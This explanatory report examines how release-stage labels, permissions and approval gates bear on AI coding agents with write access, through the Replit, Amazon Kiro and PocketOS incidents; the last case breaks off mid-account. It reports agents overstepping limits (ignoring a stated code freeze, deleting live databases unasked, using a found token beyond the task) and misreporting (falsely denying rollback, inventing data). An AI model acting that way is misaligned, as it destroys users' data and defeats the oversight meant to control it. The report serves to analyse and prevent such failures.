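# Release stages and production-access controls for AI agents with write access

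## Release stages, write access and who answers for an agent's errors

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by acting in other computer systems as well as writing text. Companies use agents to fix code, reconfigure cloud servers and edit databases. These systems are often in production, meaning that they are live and real users and data depend on them. Vendors often label these agents "beta", "preview" or "early access". The labels come from ordinary software publishing, where they mark a product's release stage, or how mature the vendor considers it. When a beta agent deletes a customer's records, it is not obvious how the label affects who bears the loss, or whether the agent should have had access to the records.

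Agents with write access are fairly recent. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that modify something outside the agent. The share of use that went to modifying tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts, so the figures may reflect what developers were trying out more than what ran in daily operations.

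### How an agent changes a live system

The model inside an agent cannot access a database by itself. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains how an application acts on the model's requests. A programmer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To use one, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the chosen inputs. The programmer's application runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which then picks its next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but its customers write and run the code that handles the great majority of tool traffic.

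The application also needs a credential, usually a secret key or token that identifies the caller to the database. The database checks only whether that credential permits the command, and if it does, the database's interface executes it. If the credential permits deletion, a deletion based on a misunderstanding will therefore go through.

Write access is permission to create, change or delete something in a system. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the May 2026 guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one example from the guidance, an organisation sets up an agent to install security patches and gives it broad write access across the file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow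 it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

### Reading, proposing, changing and deleting

A read-only agent can inspect a system and report on it. An agent that proposes changes can also draft them, such as a database command or a code edit, for a person or another system to apply or reject. An agent needs write access to production only to change or delete something there itself.

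Databases can separate read access from each kind of write access. *Privileges*, a page in the documentation for the widely used PostgreSQL database, lists separate permissions for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows, and for emptying a table. Normally, only a new table's owner and the database's superusers can access it, so an operator can give an agent permission only to read it.

The tools that connect agents to such systems are labelled much more roughly. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for these connections, lets a tool's author label it as read-only, additive or destructive. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. An agent application can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, but the protocol's maintainers warn that a dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. They call the labels hints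 and advise developers to use access controls for guarantees.

Permission to make a change doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo it. Suppose an agent has to mark dormant accounts in a customer table as inactive, and marks the wrong ones. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this kind of error in *Can You Undo It?* using SQLite, a small database engine. The update tool they examined made each change permanent before it reported back, so a later ROLLBACK, the command that cancels an unfinished change, had nothing to cancel. Recovery worked when the researchers had saved the old values beforehand and nobody had altered the same row in the meantime.

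Undoing a mistake can also cause new damage. In another of their tests, a tool created a table and a user later added a row to it. Dropping the table restored the database to its state before the tool acted, but it also deleted the user's row.

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back, and that no outsider has already seen or acted on the changed version. They sort actions into five classes on this basis. An agent may freely take actions with no effect, and may take restorable ones if it notifies someone afterwards. If it can only compensate for an action's effects, it should ask first unless it has a pre-approved budget. It should always ask before an action that is hard to recover from, and should never take an irreversible action on its own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies the same reasoning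 to consequences outside the system, since reverting a file does not retract a software release. It therefore ties the amount of review before an action to how hard the action is to repair.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still around 8,000 calls, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Deploying fixes to production web applications was among the higher-risk groups of activity. Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulations or see any human review that its customers carried out later.

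### What the release stages promise

The table condenses Google Cloud's current published definitions of its release stages, which are fairly typical. A service level agreement (SLA) is a vendor's promise of a minimum level of service, such as a percentage of time online.

| Stage | Availability | Support and stability | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Closed group, by invitation | No SLA or support obligation; may be unstable and may never reach release | Validating prototypes |
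| Alpha | Limited, typically by invitation | No SLA or support obligation; features may be missing | Generally test environments |
| Beta | Often publicly announced | No SLA or support obligation unless the terms provide one | Broader customer testing and use |
| Preview | Often publicly announced | No SLA or support commitment; features may be missing | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise |
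| General availability (GA) | All customers | SLA where applicable | Production |

General availability is the stage at which a vendor offers a product for production use under its full terms. Anything released earlier can be called a "beta service", whatever name the vendor uses. Google Cloud's Deprecation Policy, which sets the terms for retiring products, does not cover Google's beta services, so a customer who builds on one has less protection against sudden change.

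Vendors change the names of their release stages and use the same name to mean different things. Google Cloud (2014) dropped its "preview" and "limited preview" phases because they were confusing, and adopted alpha and beta. *And then there were two* (Google Cloud, 2020) announced that new products would launch in only two stages, Preview and General Availability. Preview now has a narrower meaning than beta did, since Google reserves previews for test environments by default. Some other vendors describe a preview as suitable for production workloads. A customer who knows only that an agent is "in preview" therefore can't tell whether the vendor intends it to run on live data.

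Google Cloud's service terms group "Early Access", "Alpha", "Beta", "Preview", "Experimental" and similar names together. Google supplies everything in this group "as is", with no SLA, no indemnity (a promise to cover the other party's losses from third-party claims) and a lower liability cap (the most one party can recover from the other under the contract). The terms also cover GA products that contain a beta component, such as a new model, so an agent can be at two release stages at once. In that case, Google's commitments unrelated to the beta component still apply to the rest of the product.

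### Permissions, gates and blast radius

The vendor assigns a product's release stage, while the customer mostly decides what the product may access, so the two vary independently. A generally available (GA) agent with administrator credentials for production can erase the whole database, while a beta agent with read-only credentials can't erase any of it. The beta agent may still report something false, or leak what it reads if it has a way to send data out.

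Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes permissions that users set for each kind of action: always allow, needs approval, or block. People loosen such settings as they get used to a product. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, its coding agent, newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped watching it. Users can therefore give an agent more freedom to act while its release stage stays the same.

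The standard rule for setting permissions is least privilege, under which an account gets only the permissions its task needs. It is meant to limit the blast radius, the most damage one error can do given what the agent can reach. An agent whose key opens only one table in staging, a copy of the live system used for tests, has a small blast radius. If its key opens the company's entire cloud account, the blast radius is very large, even if the agent's task is to correct a single row. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose owner reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments.

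A deployment gate is a condition that an agent, or a change it proposes, must satisfy before reaching production. The condition might be a set of automated tests, a second engineer's review or a trial period in an isolated environment. An approval gate is a deployment gate that requires a person to approve a particular action before it runs.

Approval gates demand a lot of people's attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded benchmark runs of an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and counted where different rules would have paused it. A simple rule separating reads from writes would have interrupted 652 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, and a person who clicks "yes" by habit offers little protection. These are good reasons to reserve approval gates for actions that are hard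 to reverse and to handle the rest through narrow permissions and backups.

Staged rollout means releasing a change to a small share of systems first and widening the release only if nothing breaks. It suits a software update that goes to a thousand servers, but it offers no protection against a single command that drops the only copy of a table. The cyber security agencies recommend a similar approach for the agent itself, which they call graduated autonomy, where operators widen its permissions in steps and narrow them after failures.

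Where a control sits matters a great deal. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changes to the harness, the software around a model, and not to the model itself. A harness can hold back a tool call until a person approves it, or it can contain only a written instruction to the model to ask before deleting. The agencies caution that agents may bypass such instructions in pursuit of an objective, so an instruction does not amount to an approval gate. A database key without delete permission blocks any deletion attempted with it, whatever the model does.

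### The parties and three kinds of responsibility

Several parties are usually involved in a single agent action. A model developer trains the model. A tool vendor builds the agent, or the tools it calls, and sells them or gives them away. An infrastructure provider hosts the database or servers. The customer connects these, supplies the credentials and sets the permissions. The customer's own users, whose data or service is at stake, may not know that an agent is involved. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it supplies the model, the agent and the cloud.

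A tool may not come from a company. Stein found that only 8,469 of the 177,436 tools came from servers that the standard's public lists mark as official, meaning a registered commercial entity publishes them. Official servers were much more popular, with 45 million of 78 million downloads, but the other 33 million downloads were of software from other publishers, including open-source developers with whom the customer may have no contract.

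Suppose an agent wipes a customer table. Causal responsibility concerns whose acts or omissions contributed to the loss, and several parties can share it. The model generated the wrong command, the tool vendor's interface ran it without confirmation, the customer issued a key with far too much access, and the infrastructure provider may have kept the backups where the same key could reach them. The sequence of events can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that a single outcome may come from a chain of decisions across several agents with fragmented logs, and that the same prompt can produce a different action the next time, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce the error.

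Contractual responsibility depends on what the parties agreed, so a vendor whose product caused most of the damage may owe little for it. Google Cloud's terms make the customer responsible for its own data unless the agreement expressly provides otherwise or the law requires otherwise. A beta clause shifts more of the risk to the customer.

Statutes and courts determine legal responsibility, and a contract can only partly displace it. For example, Google's liability cap for beta services does not override any exceptions in the main agreement for death or injury from negligence, for fraud, or for anything the law does not allow a party to limit. The customer's users usually have no agreement with the model developer or the tool vendor, and they complain first to the business they deal with. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that such people need a way to challenge an agent's action without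 access to the company's internal agent console. A customer that accepts a beta clause gives up part of its own claim against the vendor, but the clause does not generally reduce what the customer owes its users.

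## Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025

Replit's coding agent was already generally available when it deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Replit is a browser-based platform for building and hosting applications. Its agent writes code from plain-language requests, a practice called vibe coding. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. He had told the agent in writing not to change anything.

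### Release stage and marketing

Replit released the second version of its agent on 25 February 2025 in early access for paying subscribers, who had to turn it on in their settings, according to Ben's Bites' *What's new with Replit Agent v2*. In a talk that spring, *Building Replit Agent v2*, Replit's president said it became generally available in late March. The team rushed that release because early users had responded so well. The new version often worked for 10 to 15 minutes without human input, compared with a couple of minutes at most for the first. Replit aimed it at non-technical people, and only about one user in ten still edited the code by hand.

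Replit's marketing stressed safety. In April, its *Secure vibe coding made simple* described customers' apps as "secure, by default". In May, Replit launched App History, which let users return an app to an earlier state. Soto (2025), writing for Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, said in *Replit App History* that users could now work with the agent "without fear" because they could always roll back. A new customer in July therefore saw a finished product with an advertised undo function.

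### From the trial to the deletion

Lemkin first blogged about Replit on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He was building a front end for a database of business contacts and used Replit for everything, including the database, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the work at more than 100 hours over nine days.

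By the eighth day, Lemkin was complaining of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software, by typing it into the chat. One directive read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes.

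It then deleted the production database. Many reports give the date as 18 July, but in a post from that day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin dated the deletion to the day before. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had run a command without permission, according to Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text, not a log, but most published accounts rest on screenshots of that conversation.

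The loss is usually reported as records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. Tom's Hardware took both figures from the agent's summary, and SaaStr later repeated them. Lemkin and Replit both called it a production database, but SaaStr was still building the app, so it is unclear how many outside users depended on the database.

### False statements and recovery

Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases, according to posts by Lemkin collected in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

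Fortune and Gizmodo credit Lemkin with restoring the data, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both can be right if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's systems carried it out, which fits his own posts. Reports also disagree about the invented data. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) presents it as part of an attempt to hide the deletion, but Lemkin was already complaining of invented data the day before he discovered the loss, so at least some of it cannot have been part of a cover-up.

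The rollback worked because each App History checkpoint recorded the database as well as the code. Soto explains that Neon kept a history of every change to the data, typically for up to seven days. To restore an app, Replit asked Neon for a branch, a version of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, and replaced the current database with it. Replit told users in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reversed database changes, as The Stack pointed out in *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. But the agent had no access to Replit's documentation.

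SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it until the retention period ended, he might have lost the data permanently. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly argues that the faults that lead an agent to cause damage also undermine its attempts at repair, and that recovery may therefore need systems outside the agent.

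### An instructed freeze and an enforced one

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the text that the model received. It made some outputs less likely, but it did not change the agent's access to the database. Replit's software kept running the agent's commands with a credential that still allowed writes.

Repeating the freeze instruction eleven times did not change the agent's credential. Replit's *July 11, 2025* release notes, published about a week before the deletion, introduced documentation for `replit.md`, a file in which users describe a project's preferences and coding style for the agent. Writing the freeze there would not have helped either, because it would still have reached the model only as text.

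An enforced freeze takes effect outside the model. The operator can withdraw the agent's write access to the database, or the software around the model can refuse every change until a person lifts the freeze. Freezing code requires a similar block on editing files and publishing new versions.

A live app usually has to keep recording new data during a code freeze, so the operator can't make the whole database read-only. The app and the agent therefore need separate credentials. What each credential can access is the central issue in the PocketOS case of April 2026. SaaStr concluded that Replit's architecture at the time made it impossible to enforce a true code freeze.

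### Whether the customer should have known better

Lemkin can be criticized for experimenting on live data. He wrote after the deletion that his chief technology officer had taught him never to touch the production database. He had also carried on after seeing the agent ignore his freezes for days. SaaStr's account mentions no separate backup, which would have been a sensible precaution whatever Replit promised.

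However, the product did not give him a separate development database. Until Replit changed the design that month, its apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a Replit announcement carried by PulseAugur. SaaStr wrote that it had never imagined development and production would share a database. A customer who wanted to separate them had to create a second database, for instance with an outside provider, and configure the app to use the right one in each setting. An experienced developer could do that, but Replit was selling to people who did not write code. If such a customer had pasted the live database's address and password into the chat so that the agent could configure the app, the agent would again have had write access to production.

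Replit's engineers realised early in the agent's development, in 2024, that an agent with direct access might "drop or alter your database in irreversible ways", as the company later recalled on its blog. Replit had also promised separate development and production databases before Lemkin's trial. Plushcap's *Safe Vibe Coding*, a summary of a Replit post that Soto linked to on 21 May, lists them among the features that Replit was introducing. Lemkin can fairly take some blame for the missing backup and for continuing after clear warnings, but Replit decided to put experiments and live data in the same database.

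### What Replit accepted and what its terms promised

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote publicly on 20 July that the agent, while working in development, had deleted production data, and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, as NDTV reported. In the published parts of his statement, he treated the deletion as a failure of the platform and did not blame Lemkin or describe the agent as experimental. Lemkin's complaint does not appear to have relied on the agent's release stage either.

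In *Research on Teams Agreement*, a June 2025 forum post, a user reported that Replit's agreement for business teams ruled out refunds and protected customers against claims over AI-generated code only under specific conditions. If that agreement applied to Lemkin, Masad's refund went beyond what it required.

Replit's 2026 commercial agreement did not govern the incident, but it is more explicit about errors. Replit provides the platform "as is", with a warranty that it will perform materially as the documentation describes. The agreement caps liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before an incident, and excludes lost profits and business interruption. Geeks Around Globe put Lemkin's spending at a little over $600 in the first few days. A customer who had paid that much in a year could recover about $600 at most, however valuable the data.

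The same agreement limits beta features to internal evaluation and excludes them from the warranty and the indemnity. The cap applies to all of Replit's liability, including liability for finished features. A customer who lost a database would have a somewhat better argument that Replit broke its promise if the feature were generally available, but could not recover a larger sum. Replit's consumer terms go further. One 2026 clause, reproduced by ConductAtlas, disclaims responsibility for "errors, mistakes or inaccuracies of content".

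### The changes Replit announced

Separate development and production databases would have prevented the loss, because the agent would have run the same command against a development copy. Masad said on 20 July that Replit had started rolling out the separation. It was in beta by 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* adds that new apps received it first. For a time, then, the agent was generally available while the main protection against its errors was still in beta. On 1 August, Replit released a redesigned screen that made the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit's *December 05, 2025* release notes announced that its new database product was generally available and the default for new apps.

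Older apps took longer to fix. Under the earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy and their published versions could all use one database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, according to its *Development and production*.

The agent now has no permission to modify the production database and reads its contents through a read-only copy. It can still affect production indirectly, because Replit applies changes in the development database, such as a removed column, to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. A careless approval can still destroy data. For example, if a column was renamed and the user does not confirm the rename, Replit drops the old column's contents. The separation between development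 and production also covers only databases that Replit manages. A customer who stores the password to an outside database in the project has to restrict that credential separately.

Better restoration tools would not have prevented the deletion. The rollback function that recovered Lemkin's data already existed, but the agent had given him false information about it. Replit announced in its *August 1, 2025* release notes that the agent could now consult the company's documentation, which makes a false answer about rollback less likely but still possible. In the current version, a rollback reverts the database only if the user chooses to include it, so restoring only the code does not recover the data.

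The third change was a planning-only mode, which Masad described on 20 July as still in development. Replit (2025) listed it as shipped on 5 September under the name Plan mode. It lets users ask questions and draw up task lists without the agent modifying code or data. If Lemkin had been using it during the freeze, he could have kept talking to the agent without it being able to delete the database. But users have to select it, and the default, Build mode, allows changes.

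SaaStr doubted that a planning mode was a true code freeze. A user can leave it at any time, and a colleague who opens the same project in Build mode may not know about the freeze. In either case, with separate databases, the agent could still rewrite the code and wipe the development data, but it could not directly delete the live records.

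## Amazon's Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

In December 2025, Amazon had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending. Amazon engineers were using the company's coding agent, Kiro, at the time, and employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had deleted a live environment and rebuilt it. Amazon blamed user error, whereas Replit had taken the blame when its agent damaged a customer's database five months earlier.

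### Kiro's release stage

Kiro turns a plain-language request into a written specification, and then into code, documents and tests. AWS launched it in preview in July 2025 (Swaminathan and Ilinca, *Kiro is generally available*) and made it generally available on 17 November, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro into general availability with team features and CLI support* (2025). AWS (2025) confirmed the release in its weekly roundup. The outage followed in mid-December, about a month after general availability. *Incident 1442* (AI Incident Database, 2026) lists it under 15 December but marks the date as approximate.

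AWS also announced a separate, more autonomous Kiro agent at its re:Invent conference in early December, as Constellation Research's *AWS' Kiro launches autonomous agents for individual developers* reported. Accounts of the outage refer only to the Kiro coding tool, so they probably mean the generally available product.

Neither side relied on Kiro's release stage. Amazon did not excuse Kiro as new or unfinished. A beta label would have given Amazon little protection, because the engineers were its own employees and the customers who lost Cost Explorer may never have used Kiro. Any claim those customers had would depend on Cost Explorer's terms.

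### The two accounts

The Financial Times published its report late on 19 February 2026, and Amazon responded the next day. The table compares the newspaper's account, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, with Amazon's statements.

| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No description of the action |
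| Cause | Agents working without intervention; an outcome that was "entirely foreseeable" | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A customer-facing system | Cost Explorer only, in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the changes | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
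| Second incident | A production outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding assistant | No second event affected AWS |

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer had an outage in December, that engineers were using an AI tool at the time, and that the engineer involved had wider permissions than intended. They also agree that AWS made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards. Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence.

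The report of the deletion comes from the newspaper's sources, four unnamed people in the case of the December outage. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. The deletion probably happened, because Amazon published a point-by-point rebuttal and had an obvious interest in denying this detail if it was false. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS bills and a frequent critic of the company, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds cloud infrastructure from a template, but he gives no source. Using CloudFormation would explain why deletion might look like a reasonable fix, since rebuilding from a template is routine in a test environment. In production, though, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes.

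The two sides also describe the scale of the outage differently, though their accounts don't quite contradict each other. Amazon said the outage affected one of its 39 regions worldwide. Its statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* specified that this was one of two regions in mainland China. Quinn says the outage took down Cost Explorer for all of AWS's mainland China operation. Customers there would have found the outage less limited than the figure of 39 implies.

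The evidence for a second incident is weaker. Several employees described it to the Financial Times, and a senior one said there had been "at least two production outages". Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its later rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something failed on an internal system. AWS later told The Decoder about safeguards introduced after "these events", but the plural may be loose wording. The date is also unclear. A Reuters report carried by The Standard puts both outages in December, while The Decoder says only that the second happened in "recent months".

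### Testing the "user error" argument

A role in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon argues that the fault was a misconfigured role, which Kiro was using, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or with a manual action.

This is right as a claim about permissions, because a role that could not delete the environment would have stopped a person, a script or Kiro. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

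The argument shows that other tools could have deleted the environment with that role, but not that they would have, and it leaves open who chose the action. When an engineer types a deletion command, the engineer has chosen it, and when a script deletes something, its author wrote that step in advance. According to the newspaper's sources, the engineers gave Kiro a problem to solve, and the model generated deletion as the solution.

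If Kiro had proposed the same deletion with a narrower role, AWS would have refused it and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. If an engineer had worked by hand with the same broad role, the outage might not have happened either, because a person repairing a live service would probably have tried something less drastic first. This second judgement is less certain because nobody has published what the original problem was. If it is correct, the role and the agent's choice both caused the outage, and "user error, not AI" is a false dichotomy.

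Amazon's case would be stronger if it could show that its engineers make such mistakes just as often without AI. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more errors with AI tools, but its public statements include no figures. The firm CodeRabbit, however, reviewed 470 open-source code submissions and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). CodeRabbit sells code review, though, and flaws in submitted code are only loosely related to decisions about live infrastructure.

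It is also unclear who the user in "user error" is. One person ran Kiro, and someone, perhaps an administrator, set up the role. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that the engineer may not have known what the role allowed. If so, Amazon's management of access is at least as much at fault as the engineer. Quinn accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. He cannot recall AWS ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage, which is evidence about Amazon's motives but not about the cause of the outage.

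The label mostly affects reputations when the vendor and user are in the same company, but with an outside customer it would also shift blame from the vendor to the customer, because the customer configures the role. AWS has already told CRN that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take". Some statutes now limit a defendant's ability to blame an autonomous system for harm, but they do not address a vendor's defence that the system's users were at fault.

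### Why the default prompt was not enough

Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes the setting. CRN took this to mean that the agent had not bypassed Amazon's engineers. Amazon has not said whether this setting was on during the December work, and the answer affects Amazon's whole argument.

If the engineer had turned off the approval prompt, nobody saw the deletion before it ran. This fits the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Some products let users loosen such settings more than others, but an approval step that users can turn off protects only those who leave it on.

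If the prompt was on, an engineer approved the deletion, and "user error" is a much fairer description. The prompt was still a weak safeguard, because the person answering it had delegated the task and was using the overly broad role. Any mistaken belief they had about the environment or the permissions would also have affected the approval. A prompt that displays a command may also omit its consequences, such as which customers depend on the environment.

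The Financial Times' sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for their changes, but in both reported incidents they did not. The Decoder argues that Amazon's claim of simple user error is hard to reconcile with its adding peer review only afterwards. A company can respond to one person's mistake by adding a check, but in doing so Amazon in effect acknowledged that one engineer with one agent had been able to make a destructive change to production without anyone else's approval.

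### Peer review as a deployment gate

In peer review, someone other than a change's proposer must approve it before it goes ahead. Amazon's phrase "mandatory peer review for production access" could mean that the reviewer approves the access or that the reviewer approves each change. Approving access involves checking whether this engineer needs this role for this task at this time, which might have exposed the misconfigured role. A reviewer approving each change would have seen a plan to delete the environment behind a working service. Reviewing only an agent's access can miss such a deletion, because the agent may choose it after the access is approved.

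Reviewing each change catches more problems but takes longer. If an agent proposes 40 production changes a day and a colleague needs 15 minutes to check each one, the reviews take ten hours, more than a working day. Waiting for a reviewer during an outage also prolongs it, so companies usually need an emergency procedure to bypass review, which people can misuse. Amazon has published no figures on how much its rule slowed work.

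Quinn objects that the rule depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so they do not translate directly into a shortage of reviewers, but there are other signs of strain. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

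A reviewer can also approve a bad change in good faith, because some errors are harder to catch than an obvious deletion. CodeRabbit's David Loker told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but relied on false assumptions about the company's system and would have brought down its database.

Reducing what the agent can change leaves less to review. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers has since done this with an agent that investigates alarms. The agent connects to AWS accounts through read-only credentials, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. In one case it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the on-call engineer then decided what to do. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it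 covers diagnosis, not repair.

### Amazon's review rules after the March 2026 outages

In early March 2026, a series of outages hit Amazon's retail website, which is separate from AWS. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in another outage on 5 March. It discussed the incidents on 10 March at a weekly operations meeting run by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for its e-commerce systems.

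AI's part in these outages is disputed. A document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. They may have deleted it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved a tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the 2 March outage, which the internal documents attribute partly to Amazon Q.

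Amazon nevertheless called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept if the engineer acted on an AI tool's false advice. The incident did differ from the reported Kiro deletion, because a person made the change and the tool only supplied information. Amazon also conceded that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". It had made no such admission in February, when it blamed the Kiro outage on a misconfigured role.

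The most expensive outage, on 5 March, happened because somebody deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process, according to the internal documents. Skipping review is a risk whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from Business Insider's report, adds that a rule requiring two people to authorise code changes was missing or bypassed in some of the failures since the third quarter.

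Reports conflict on what Amazon did next. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, and its public statement denied introducing any new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools.

The internal documents describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review a change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of a senior sign-off rule. These are compatible because the reset applied to changes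 in critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI, so Amazon could tighten review of AI-assisted changes without adopting a rule about AI. The documents are fairly good evidence that the reset existed, but the separate sign-off rule for junior engineers remains unconfirmed.

If the reset ran on schedule, it ended in June 2026. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would meanwhile invest in lasting safeguards, both "deterministic" (applying fixed rules) and "agentic" (using AI to check changes). Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, warned TechTarget in February that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries", and that testers overwhelmed by AI-generated code would turn to AI to help check it. A fixed rule that refuses any unapproved deletion is a hard boundary, but someone has to anticipate the dangerous action and write the rule first.

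## A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database and backups, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The database was stored on a volume, or virtual disk, hosted by the cloud company Railway. To guard against accidental deletion, Railway's rules gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website. The rules did not cover deletion commands sent by other software, which is how the agent deleted the database.

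PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, both of which were on general sale. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, stressed that he had paid for the most capable model available. Neither he nor Railway cited a product's release stage to explain the incident. Railway's *Backups* page still describes its backup feature as "under development", which is the closest thing to a beta label in this case, but Railway did not mention this in its account.

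### From a staging task to a deleted volume

Crane published his account on X on 25 April, and Railway has confirmed its main steps. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses), but the token also authorised every other operation in the account.

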